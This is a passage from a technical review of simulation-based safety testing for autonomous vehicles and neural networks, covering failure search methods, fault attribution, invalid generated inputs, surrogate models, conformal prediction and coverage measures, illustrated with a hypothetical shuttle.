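Researchers had tried both methods almost entirely on simple academic driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied them to a commercial autonomous truck, working with engineers from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the final comparison:

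| Method | Runs | Share ending in collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The random runs show that the truck's planner was reliable in this scenario, but not how reliable. By the zero-failure rule, 2,000 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 1 in 670. A simple driver model used for comparison collided in 40% of its random runs.

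AST rewards likely errors, yet its error sequences were far less likely than those from DiFS. Its settings explain part of this, because a large fixed penalty $\alpha$ favors any collision over none, however improbable the errors that cause it. In preliminary trials, reducing $\alpha$ from 10,000 to 500 produced much likelier sequences but lowered the share of collisions from 96% to 45%.

The DiFS runs contained nine collisions. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s² to avoid the other vehicle, which was more than it could do. Warner and colleagues classed the other five as failures of the planner. They also extracted the common patterns from AST's colliding sequences, and these patterns reproduced collisions in every scenario they tried. An engineer can learn more from such a pattern than from a single collision, because it shows which errors matter and when.

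All the likelihoods depend on the noise model, which Warner and colleagues set as an upper limit on the errors a sensor could make while meeting its specification, without measuring a real sensor. For a vehicle 50 metres away, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. They argue that a truck with a compliant sensor should do at least as well as in the simulation. But the model treats errors at successive moments as independent, so it assigns almost no probability to a long run of errors in one direction, which a miscalibrated sensor that places every vehicle slightly too far to the left would produce all the time.

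### Starting from near misses

Foresee, the tool presented in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, looks for failures close to runs that passed. It predicts the paths of nearby road users in a collision-free simulation and picks out the moments when a small change might have caused a crash. It then extracts a few seconds around each moment, changes the nearest vehicle's model or steering, and runs four variants of the clip.

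The study tested two learned driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, on 103 and 111 routes that they had completed without a failure. It compared Foresee with three other ways of choosing moments. One picked them at random. Another used SelfOracle, which flags moments when the camera images look unfamiliar. An exhaustive search, which the researchers could afford only for InterFuser, tried every second of every route. Excluding the exhaustive search, the experiment took 34,416 simulations. These are the average numbers of collisions with ten-second clips and up to four moments per route:

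| Choice of moments | InterFuser | Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| Every second | 233 | – |

Across both systems, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the advantage came from InterFuser. On Transfuser, the difference from random choice was statistically very small. Picking moments when another road user was near found 34 collisions there, although it examined twice as many moments. Foresee found 40% as many collisions as the exhaustive search, in about a tenth of the time.

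These numbers include all collisions, whoever caused them. The study describes its changes as small and realistic, but it drew the nearest vehicle's new steering value at random from the simulator's full range. About 90 of Foresee's 122 collisions were sideways collisions with other vehicles. In some of these, the other vehicle may have swerved into a car that was driving properly.

### What a found collision establishes

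A collision that recurs when the tester reruns the scenario shows that this version of the software fails in that scenario in that simulator. The rerun matters because some simulators give different results for identical inputs.

A failure is most useful when it leads engineers to a fault they did not know about. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched for conflicts between driving functions, such as cruise control accelerating while pedestrian protection brakes. Their search found an average of 5.9 conflicts in one version of an industrial system and 7.2 in another. The company's engineers confirmed that these were real faults they had not known about. Foresee exposed a similar weakness in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. When another vehicle edged into its lane, Apollo planned a sharp swerve to avoid it, began to weave, and sometimes drifted out of the lane into a wall or pole.

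Many other collisions are weak evidence about the system under test, so the tester has to check whether the scenario could happen at all. In some simulations the other vehicles replay recorded paths and never brake, even when the tested car stops in front of them. *AETHER* (2026) examined 200 vehicle collisions in such traffic for which the tested car was not at fault. Another vehicle hit the tested car from behind in 98% of them, and the tested car had braked hard just before the collision in only 6%. When the other vehicles could react, the rate of not-at-fault collisions fell by 28 percentage points, while the rate of at-fault collisions hardly changed.

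A possible scenario may still be outside the ODD. If the simulated shuttle hits a pedestrian on a wet road, the collision doesn't count against a claim about dry roads. But it does raise the question of whether the shuttle would notice the rain and stop operating.

Within the ODD, a collision indicates a defect only if the vehicle under test could have avoided it. According to figures collected by Li and colleagues, other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents found by the tool AV-Fuzzer and 10 of the 31 found by another, DriveFuzz. They also caused all 1,109 accidents in a study that placed them at random and moved them at constant speed.

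Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on the standard applied. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of the shuttle while it is travelling at 20 km/h. With braking at 5 m/s², a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react needs 7.3 metres to stop, but a computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 4.2. The collision is therefore a defect if the shuttle is expected to react as fast as the computer, even though the human driver could not have avoided it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies a human standard, using models of a "careful and competent" driver taken from regulations to attribute responsibility.

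Simpler rules for assigning fault are easier to automate but can excuse bad driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) treats a vehicle as not at fault if it is stationary at contact. Under that rule, a shuttle that stopped abruptly across a cyclist's path would not be at fault.

The tester also has to check that the oracle's verdict is correct. In the Foresee study, vehicles started each clip slightly above the road because some maps contained invisible objects that would otherwise have caused false collisions. Many failures may also be repeats. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which only four of the 52 accidents found by a tool called DoppelTest were distinct.

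### When the test itself is wrong

Wrong verdicts are especially common when a program generates images to test a neural network. A typical generator takes a picture of a 5 that the network recognises and alters it until the network gives a different answer. It then reports a failure, assuming the picture still shows a 5. But the altered picture may no longer show any digit, or it may look like a 6, in which case a network that answers "6" is right.

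Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked the reported failures of five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. They had 220 people assess the images, with two people assigned to each image. An image was valid if both could recognise it as belonging to the task, and it was a true failure only if it also still showed the original digit or object. Two automated checkers also assessed the validity of the same images, based on how closely they resembled the network's training data.

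The automated checkers accepted 84% of the images, and their verdicts matched human judgments in 78% of cases. But valid images often no longer showed what the original did. Among the valid house-number images, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. The generator Sinvad did particularly badly on house numbers. Of 100 images it reported as failures, people judged 67 valid, but only about six of those were true failures.

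The automated checkers could not have caught this, because a clear picture of a 6 resembles the training data. They also misjudged validity. They accepted incoherent patchworks of familiar textures when checking photographs, and they rejected most of one generator's handwritten digits because the background wasn't fully black, although people could read them easily. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore relied solely on human judgments, collected from 364 people.

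The study by Riccio and Tonella was small, with one digit and one type of object as starting points and at most 100 images per generator and task. Its percentages may not carry over to driving. But the same problem would arise if a generator added so much fog to the shuttle's camera images that no person could see the pedestrian. The shuttle's failure to detect the pedestrian would then not show that its detector is faulty, although it might show that the shuttle shouldn't operate in such fog.

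### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Suppose a search runs the shuttle 2,000 times and 140 runs end in valid collisions. The resulting 7% measures how often the search found collisions, as in the comparison by Sorokin and colleagues. In the preliminary truck trials, changing only AST's learning rate, which controls how strongly each result alters the agent's behaviour, moved the share of collisions between 3% and 96%.

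To estimate the probability of failure on the street, the operator needs to know how often encounters like those in the 140 collisions occur there. Suppose all the collisions lie in one failure region, where people run out less than 6 metres ahead. The same 140 collisions could then correspond to a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ if railings line the kerb, which is a fifth of the operator's limit, or $2 \times 10^{-3}$ if there are no railings, which is 200 times the limit.

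Real gaps can be even larger. For the lunar lander, AST produced failures in 91% of its samples, but the failure probability estimated from random testing was $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Delecki and colleagues needed two billion random runs for that estimate, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core.

### Whether repairs make the system safer

How much a repair helps depends on how often the fault would have caused failures in use. One fault that causes a failure every five years matters as much as a thousand faults that each cause one every 5,000 years, like those in Edward Adams's 1980 IBM study. Zhao and colleagues warn that a search could find many rare faults while random driving finds fewer but more important ones.

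To compare the two approaches, they adapt a model that Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini published in 1998. It measures a testing method by how reliable the system is after testing and repair, called delivered reliability, rather than by the number of faults found. In the simplest version, the system has a single failure region, and a random scenario from the operational profile falls in it with probability $q$. If any test hits the region, the developers repair it completely. Otherwise the failure probability stays at $q$.

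The chance that $t$ operational tests all miss the region is $(1-q)^t$. If each directed test hits it with probability $d$, the chance that $t$ directed tests all miss is $(1-d)^t$. The expected failure probability after testing is therefore

$$q(1-q)^t \quad\text{for operational testing}, \qquad q(1-d)^t \quad\text{for directed testing.}$$

Directed testing does better exactly when $d$ is greater than $q$. That may sound easy to achieve, but it depends on what draws the search. Take the shuttle's trouble with slow walkers from the care home, for which $q = 3 \times 10^{-5}$, and a budget of 2,000 tests:

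| How the tests are chosen | Chance that a test hits the region | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the profile | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Evenly over the parameter space | $10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| By a search drawn to slow walkers | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| By a search drawn to sprinters | $10^{-6}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

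The search drawn to sprinters would repeatedly hit the shuttle's other failure region, so it might look like the most productive method. But that region has a probability of one in a million, and repairing it would leave an expected failure probability of $2.99 \times 10^{-5}$. Running 2,000 operational tests instead would have a 94% chance of finding no failure, but the small chance of finding the slow walkers makes the expected failure probability after repair slightly lower, at $2.93 \times 10^{-5}$. Both figures are about three times the operator's limit.

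Directed testing can also mean dividing the tests equally among types of encounter. Zhao and colleagues show that this works best when the failures belong to a type that is rare in traffic. Suppose the operator distinguishes 20 types and gives each 100 of the 2,000 tests. If a fault affects only one type and causes failure in one in 1,000 encounters of that type, the 100 tests have a 9.5% chance of finding it. If the type makes up 0.1% of traffic, operational testing would include about two such encounters and have a 0.2% chance of finding the fault. If it makes up 40% of traffic, operational testing would include about 800 and have a 55% chance. Equal division is more likely than operational testing to find the fault if the type's share of traffic is well below one divided by the number of types, and less likely if the share is well above that.

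The model treats $d$ as fixed, although it changes from round to round as the search learns. The model also assumes that each repair is complete and causes no new failures, which is harder to defend for learned systems. Developers often repair a neural network by training it further, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault. If retraining removed the sprinter region but created a new failure region with a probability of 2 in a million, the shuttle would be less safe than before. Rerunning the old collision scenarios would show that the shuttle now passes them, but it would not reveal the new region.

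## Using a surrogate model without trusting it too far

A search that runs 2,000 simulations of the shuttle at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours. A surrogate model predicts an outcome in a fraction of a second, so the search can consider many more encounters in the same time, but the tester then relies on some predicted outcomes that nobody has simulated.

### Where a surrogate enters a search

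Nejati and colleagues classified 14 papers on surrogate-assisted search by the purpose of the surrogate:

- **Computing fitness** (eight papers). The surrogate predicts the score, such as the smallest gap between shuttle and pedestrian, in place of a simulation.
- **Guiding test generation** (three papers). The surrogate marks out the part of the search domain where failures seem likely, and the algorithm creates its next tests there.
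- **Selecting candidates** (three papers). The surrogate decides which tests enter or stay in the search, for example by choosing the starting population.

The papers also differed in how much they used the simulator, though in all of them some tests were never simulated because of a surrogate's prediction. Seven used a single surrogate in place of the simulator during the search and simulated only the final tests. Three used the surrogate to discard unpromising tests and simulated the rest. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) filters drone tests this way and also examines whether filtering makes the remaining tests less varied. The other four papers used an ensemble, meaning several surrogates that predict the same thing, and simulated a test when the predictions disagreed.

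### Train, predict, simulate, retrain

*Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents SAMOTA, a search built around an ensemble of surrogate models. The search is many-objective, meaning that it treats each safety requirement as a separate goal and tries to find at least one violation of each.

Its ensemble combines three kinds of model. Polynomial regression fits a smooth curve to the scores. A radial basis function network is a small neural network whose units each respond to inputs near one point. A Gaussian process, also called Kriging, assumes that similar encounters have similar scores. A common version gives the scores of encounters $x$ and $x'$ the correlation

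$$\exp\Big(-\sum_l \theta_l\,(x_l - x'_l)^2\Big)$$

where $l$ runs over the parameters and $\theta_l$ sets how quickly the correlation fades as parameter $l$ changes. The Gaussian process predicts a score from the simulated encounters nearby and attaches a margin of error, which is small close to those encounters and grows with distance from them.

The search then repeats this loop:

1. Simulate a small, varied set of scenarios and store their scores in a database.
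2. Train an ensemble on the database for each requirement that no test has violated yet.
3. Run an evolutionary search for many rounds using only the predicted scores.
4. For each requirement, simulate the scenario with the worst predicted score and the one on which the models disagree most. If the three models predict gaps of 3.1, 2.8 and 0.4 metres, the disagreement is 2.7 metres.
5. Group the most dangerous scenarios in the database into clusters, train a local surrogate for each cluster, search within it, and simulate the best candidate.
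6. Add all the new results to the database and return to step 2.

Simulating the scenario whose outcome the ensemble is least certain about may not reveal a failure, but it corrects the ensemble where its predictions are least reliable. If the search simulated only the most promising scenarios, it would keep improving the surrogate around failures it already predicts.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested Pylot, an open driving system, against six requirements in a detailed simulator that took five to ten minutes per scenario. They ran each search for two hours and repeated every experiment 20 times. Two many-objective searches without surrogates completed only about five rounds in that time and did not find violations of significantly more requirements than random testing did. SAMOTA completed more than 800 rounds by relying almost entirely on surrogate predictions. A run of SAMOTA did better than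 a run of random testing about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. However, SAMOTA started with an empty database and needed time to learn, so it was slower than one of the searches without surrogates for the first 40 minutes.

These results come from one driving system in one simulator. They also count the requirements for which a search found at least one violation, so a search could score well by finding one failure region per requirement while missing several others.

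### Two replication studies

Nejati and colleagues revisited two of their earlier methods to see whether the results held. The first was NSGAII-DT, which Ben Abdessalem, Nejati, Briand and Stifter published in 2018. It alternates the genetic search NSGA-II with a decision tree, a model that splits the search domain by rules such as "pedestrian faster than 2 metres per second". The tree identifies regions with many dangerous scenarios, and the next rounds of the search stay inside them. Ul Haq and colleagues do not count such a tree as a surrogate because it doesn't replace any simulations, but Nejati and colleagues include it under guiding test generation.

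The original study tested an emergency braking system. The replication tested an automated parking system in a scenario where a hidden pedestrian steps into the car's path. Both studies allowed time for at least 1,000 simulations.

| | Emergency braking (original) | Automated parking (replication) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct failures, NSGA-II alone | 411 | 639 |
| Distinct failures, with decision trees | 731 | 1,733 |
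| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The main finding therefore held on a second system, but other findings did not. In the original study, the surrogate-assisted search produced better-spread solutions, but in the replication the two methods had almost equal spread. An early lead on hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible scores the best solutions cover, also disappeared by the end.

Nejati and colleagues concluded that some of the metrics were part of the problem. Two of the three quality measures can be misleading when the number of solutions changes during the search, as it does in NSGAII-DT. Hypervolume does not have this weakness and gave the most consistent results. They also found the criterion for distinct failures too loose, because two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in any input value, even if a pedestrian had moved only a centimetre. They recommended counting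 only failures that are valid and substantially different. The original fitness functions had also accepted some collisions in which the pedestrian walked into the side of the car, so the replication rewarded only frontal collisions.

The other method, ARIsTEO, builds an approximation of a whole control system that takes less computation to run. It searches for failures in the approximation, checks them on the original model, and improves the approximation when a failure does not occur in the original. Nejati and colleagues compared ARIsTEO's results from three years of ARCH, a competition for tools that test control systems. With the same settings each year, most results were stable. Some of the largest changes came from mistakes in the set-up. For one requirement, ARIsTEO found a violation in all 50 trials in 2020, each time on the first simulation. Someone had entered the requirement with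 two terms swapped, and the simulated time was too short. With both mistakes corrected, ARIsTEO found none in 2021 or 2022.

Efficiency is also hard to compare. Computing time depends on the machine. Counting simulations avoids that problem but leaves out the time spent training surrogates. The satellite model takes about an hour and a half per run, and the full set of experiments on it would have taken around 50 years, so the original study estimated the time from faster models.

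### What newer surrogates predict

Later work has changed what the surrogate learns. Training a system by reinforcement learning already produces a log of situations and outcomes, so no extra data collection is needed. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses this log to train a model that predicts the probability of failure, then searches for situations where that probability is high. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO with a second objective that favors tests that differ from one another.

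*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single prediction with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation unfolds step by step. Given a parking layout, for example, the model predicts the system's next action, what the system observes afterwards, and whether the attempt has ended in failure. DreamTest runs several of these predicted attempts and averages their predicted failures into a score, which the search uses to decide which layouts to simulate. With the same number of simulations, it found 29% more new failures in parking, 22% more in keeping a simulated humanoid upright, and 79% more in driving than the best combination of an earlier surrogate and a search algorithm. These counts exclude exact repeats of failures already in the log, which earlier evaluations had allowed.

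Sorokin and colleagues use a model to predict whether the simple and detailed simulators would give the same verdict on a scenario, rather than to predict the driving system's behaviour. Scenarios with predicted agreement run in the simple simulator, and the rest run in the detailed one. Across three driving scenarios, this method found an average of 1.6 times as many confirmed failures as a search with a conventional surrogate. The time saved is limited because every scenario still has to be simulated, and in the pedestrian test the simple simulator was only 1.8 times as fast as the detailed one.

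### False alarms and missed failures

A surrogate can raise false alarms or miss failures. If it predicts a collision and the simulator shows none, the tester has wasted a 30-second simulation. If it predicts a safe outcome for an encounter that would have ended in a collision, the tester skips the simulation and never learns of the failure. Sorokin and colleagues draw the same distinction for their two simulators and call missed failures the more critical error.

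The shuttle example shows how little a surrogate's accuracy reveals about missed failures. The operator draws a million encounters from the operational profile. On average, they include one collision with a sprinter and 30 with slow walkers from the care home. Suppose the surrogate flags 10,000 encounters for simulation and clears the rest, meaning that the tester accepts them as safe without simulating them:

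| | Would collide | Would not collide |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 9,999 |
| Cleared | 30 | 989,970 |

This surrogate is right about 99% of the encounters, yet it misses 30 of the 31 collisions. A surrogate that always predicted no collision would miss all 31 and still be right 99.997% of the time. Average accuracy here mostly reflects the number of false alarms, since correcting all 30 missed collisions would raise it by only 0.003 percentage points.

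Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of real failures that the surrogate flags, here 1 in 31. Precision is the share of flagged encounters that really fail, here 1 in 10,000. Xu and colleagues evaluate surrogates by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines both measures across all flagging thresholds. *DreamTest* scored 97% higher than the best earlier surrogate on parking, 12% higher on the humanoid and 39% higher on driving. These results are good evidence of better ranking, but they don't give the number of failures missed at the threshold a tester would use.

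Raising the confidence threshold for trusting the simple simulator sends more scenarios to the detailed one and lowers the risk of missing failures. In their experiments, Sorokin and colleagues set the threshold with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the classifier's error rate on scenarios where the simulators agree and on those where they disagree. A tester making a safety claim would have reason to set it higher.

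### Training data from a search

The shuttle's surrogate could miss the slow walkers because its training data contained none. A search that concentrates on sprinters produces hundreds of simulations of people running out at close range and few of anyone walking slowly at middle distance. Measuring recall on held-out results from the same search would not reveal the gap, because those results mostly involve sprinters too.

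Public datasets can also be unlike real traffic. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a car would leave its lane. They used 6,122 tests, half of which ended in failure, from a set of more than 32,000 that three generators had designed to push the car towards or over the lane boundary. This balance helps a classifier learn to recognise failures, but it makes precision look much better than it would be in use. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of failures and 90% of passes has a precision of 90% on balanced data, but below 1% if 1 in 1,000 tests fails.

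Their best classifiers used both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering. Behaviour data are available only during or after a run, so a tester who wants to skip the run would have to use the road's shape alone or borrow behaviour data from an earlier version of the software.

Reusing old results also carries a risk, because logs from reinforcement learning record outcomes from a system that was still changing. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking layouts with the finished system. They found that 71 recorded failures had become passes and 20 recorded passes had become failures, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. The 20 new failures are more worrying, because they make up about three in ten of the finished system's failures. A surrogate trained on the log would have learned to predict passes for those layouts. The same could happen if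 the shuttle operator trained a surrogate on version 1.0 and used it to clear encounters for version 1.1.

### Auditing the cleared encounters

The operator can check the surrogate by simulating some of the encounters it cleared. Suppose the operator simulates a random 3,000 of the 990,000 cleared encounters, which takes 25 hours of computing, and all of them pass. The zero-failure rule then gives an upper bound of about $3/3{,}000 = 10^{-3}$ on the failure probability among cleared encounters, with 95% confidence.

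That limit is a hundred times the operator's target of $10^{-5}$. The cleared encounters could include about 990 missed collisions without exceeding it, whereas the claim allows ten collisions in the whole million. The surrogate in the table, which misses 30, would pass this audit 91% of the time.

Lowering the limit to the target takes about 297,000 audited encounters, almost as many as the 300,000 that the operator would need without a surrogate. The surrogate saves almost no simulations because it cleared almost every encounter, so nearly all the unproven probability lies among the cleared ones. The audit is still useful for catching gross errors. If the surrogate missed a collision in 1 of every 100 cleared encounters, 3,000 simulations would almost certainly find one.

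The audit limits how many missed failures could remain only if the operator picks the audited encounters at random. Choosing those with the smallest predicted gaps, or those on which an ensemble disagrees, is a better way to look for missed failures but gives no such limit. If the audit finds a collision and the developers retrain the surrogate on it, the operator needs a fresh random sample, because the new surrogate has learned from the old sample.

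### Conformal prediction

One way to attach a guarantee to the surrogate's predictions is conformal prediction, which measures the surrogate's errors on simulations it was not trained on. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys the method's uses in autonomous systems, including verification before deployment and monitoring in operation.

For the shuttle, the operator would draw $n$ new encounters from the profile, simulate them, and record by how much the surrogate overestimated each gap. The safety margin is the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where

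$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the operator will accept. With 99 encounters and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the operator subtracts 0.8 metres from every predicted gap. For the next encounter drawn from the profile, the chance that the true gap is smaller than the corrected prediction is at most 5%. Clearing only encounters with a corrected gap above zero therefore keeps the chance of clearing a collision to 5% or less.

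The guarantee does not require an accurate surrogate, but a poor one produces a large margin and so clears few encounters. The guarantee does require that the $n$ encounters and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one profile. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) therefore states its guarantees for a distribution of parameters that the user supplies. If the supplied profile leaves out the care home, the guarantee does not cover encounters there.

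Reaching the shuttle's target also takes many simulations. With $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, the formula works only if $n$ is at least 99,999, and at that minimum the margin is the largest error seen. The guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give too small a margin. To be 95% confident that the margin from this particular sample is large enough, the operator needs about 300,000 encounters, as under the zero-failure rule.

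The guarantee also averages over encounters. With $\alpha = 10^{-3}$, the surrogate could be wrong about every slow walker from the care home and still meet the guarantee, because they make up only 3 in 100,000 encounters. Fan and colleagues refine their method to give separate guarantees for parts of the parameter space. This would help if slow walkers had their own part, but that part would need its own simulations.

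Adaptive sampling breaks the guarantee if it affects which encounters are used to set the surrogate's error margin. The surrogate may learn from search results, but a margin set from them describes its errors on the encounters the search favours, such as those with sprinters, rather than on random draws from the operational profile. The guarantee also does not cover encounters that the search picks later, because an optimiser looking for extreme predictions tends to find encounters where the surrogate is unusually wrong.

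### Part-X

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a tester can conclude when a search finds no failure. The method divides the search domain into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the scores in each, with negative scores meaning failure. It labels a box as passing if the lowest plausible score there is above zero, and as failing if the highest plausible score is below zero. It splits undecided boxes in two and runs more simulated tests in them, favouring points that seem likely to fail. It also continues to test labelled boxes, and the results can overturn a label.

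Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a simplified model of an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system. The parameters were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Part-X used at most 5,000 simulations in each of 50 runs, and the comparison with random sampling used 250,000. Because the parameters are angles, the estimates below give the failing volume in millionths of a cubic radian. The whole search domain is about 12,900 of these units.

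| Starting altitude | Part-X: runs that found a crash | Random: runs that found a crash | Part-X estimate | Random estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 | 0 |

Part-X found crashes more often and gave higher estimates of the failing volume. At 2,338.5 feet, where the closest simulation cleared the ground by 0.06 feet, Part-X still reported a small volume that might contain failures. An engineer can look up the boxes that make up that volume and test them further.

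The formal guarantee limits the volume that Part-X labels wrongly, but it is weak at realistic budgets. For each box labelled as passing, the proof allows a chance of error of up to

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of simulations in the box, $\alpha$ is a significance level, and $p$ is a probability that comes from the Gaussian process. The guarantee for several boxes together is the product of their values of $1-\delta$. Take ten boxes with 40 simulations each, about what an undecided box received in the F-16 runs. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and the most favourable value of $p$, which is 1, the limit on the wrongly labelled volume holds with a guaranteed probability of less than 4%. Raising this to 95% would take about 4,000 simulations per box. The experiments are therefore better evidence for Part-X than the proof is.

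The proof also assumes that the scores vary smoothly within regions of the search domain and that the settings of the Gaussian process are known, though in practice Part-X estimates some of them from its simulations. If a shuttle's ability to detect pedestrians drops sharply below a certain walking speed, and all 40 simulations in a box use pedestrians above that speed, the Gaussian process is fitted only to smooth, safe scores and Part-X may label the whole box as passing.

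With the right settings, a Gaussian process gives valid margins of error however the tester chose the points, so adaptive sampling is not a problem in itself. But Part-X's proof relies on a theorem about randomly drawn samples, and it does not show that the theorem still applies when Part-X steers many of its simulations towards likely failures.

Even a sound limit on the wrongly labelled volume would not by itself limit the failure probability, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the parameter space. If the most common encounters on the route are 50 times as frequent as they would be under an even spread, that volume must be below 1 part in 5 million of the space to guarantee a failure probability below $10^{-5}$.

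In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use a Gaussian process to search adaptively for where failures lie, but they bound the failure probability using new, independent simulations.

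## Judging what the search did not reach

Suppose the shuttle's developers have repaired the failures that earlier searches found, and a new search of 2,000 tests finds no more. The shuttle may be safe in every scenario the search can generate. But the search may be stuck in one part of its domain, or the dangerous encounters may involve something the three parameters can't describe. The search would find no failures in any of these cases, so the developers need further checks to tell them apart.

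### Restarts, planted faults and random tests

The simplest check is to restart the search from new random scenarios. If a restart finds a failure, the earlier run was stuck. If ten restarts find no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that one run of this search has less than a 26% chance of finding one. Every run may miss the same region, for example because the fitness functions give high scores to high speed at close range, so scenarios with slow walkers at middle distance score poorly until the shuttle hits one.

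If the restarts find failures, the overlap between the types they find gives a rough idea of how many types remain. Suppose one run finds 20 types of failure and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second run found 60% of the types in the first. If it also found 60% of all types, there are 25 in total, of which the two runs together have found 23. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking animals and counting how many they catch again. The method assumes that the runs are independent and that every type is equally easy to find. Two runs of the same search both favour the easy types, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

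The developers could test the search by planting a fault with a known failure region in each of 20 copies of the shuttle's software, then running the search on every copy. If it finds all 20 faults, they can be 95% confident that it would find more than 86% of such faults. Some of the failure regions should be as small as the slow walkers' region, which fills 0.01% of the search domain. Real faults may still be harder to find than planted ones.

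The developers can also run 2,000 tests spread at random over the search domain. If these find failures that the search missed, the search was stuck. If they find none, the zero-failure rule puts the failing part of the domain at no more than about 0.15% of its volume, with 95% confidence. The slow walkers' region is one-fifteenth that size, so this check could easily miss it.

These checks all use the same parameters, so none of them can reveal a danger that the parameters leave out. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an Android app with a fault that appears only when the battery is low. A testing tool that can't simulate a low battery will never find it, however long it runs. The shuttle's tests would likewise miss a child hidden behind an adult, because every scenario has only one pedestrian. The developers can look for gaps like this by collecting incident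 reports from similar vehicles and trying to recreate each incident as a scenario. If 12 of 50 incidents involved a second pedestrian, they would know to add parameters for one.

### Coverage of parameters, conditions and neurons

Coverage measures how much of something the tests have reached. For the shuttle, the developers could divide each parameter's range into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells, and run one test in each cell.

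Pairwise coverage needs fewer tests because it requires only that every combination of intervals for any two parameters appear in at least one test. For the shuttle, 100 well-chosen tests are enough. They include every combination of walking speed and distance, for example, but only a tenth of the combinations of all three parameters. If a failure depends on all three and fills one cell, the tests have about a 10% chance of including that cell.

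Testing every cell doesn't solve the problem either, because the shuttle can pass one test in a cell and fail another. The slow walkers' region fills 0.01% of the domain, and a cell fills 0.1%. If the region lies inside one cell, a random test in that cell has a 10% chance of hitting it. A thousand tests placed at random over the whole domain would have a 9.5% chance, so covering every cell adds almost nothing to the chance of finding this failure.

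ODD coverage applies the same idea to the conditions in which the shuttle may operate. The operator lists attributes such as route section, time of day and type of pedestrian, and checks that the tests include each value or combination. This is a good way to find omissions, such as having no test on the stretch of road outside the care home. But it can only find omissions among the categories on the list. If "pedestrian" is a single category, one test with a brisk walker covers it, even if no test includes a slower one.

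Code coverage is of little use for neural networks because a network typically runs the same code for every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Later studies questioned how well neuron coverage measures test quality. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that methods that seemed to find faults through high coverage probably found them by searching for adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests to increase neuron coverage and reported that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards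 particular outputs.

### Why covering every class does not give confidence

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) examines partition testing, the general idea behind many coverage measures. The tester divides all possible inputs into classes that do not overlap and tries at least one input from each. If every class were homogeneous, meaning that its inputs either all pass or all fail, one test per class would be enough to show whether the program is correct. But showing that the classes are homogeneous is as hard as proving the program correct. If they are not homogeneous, a passing test provides little evidence about the rest of its class.

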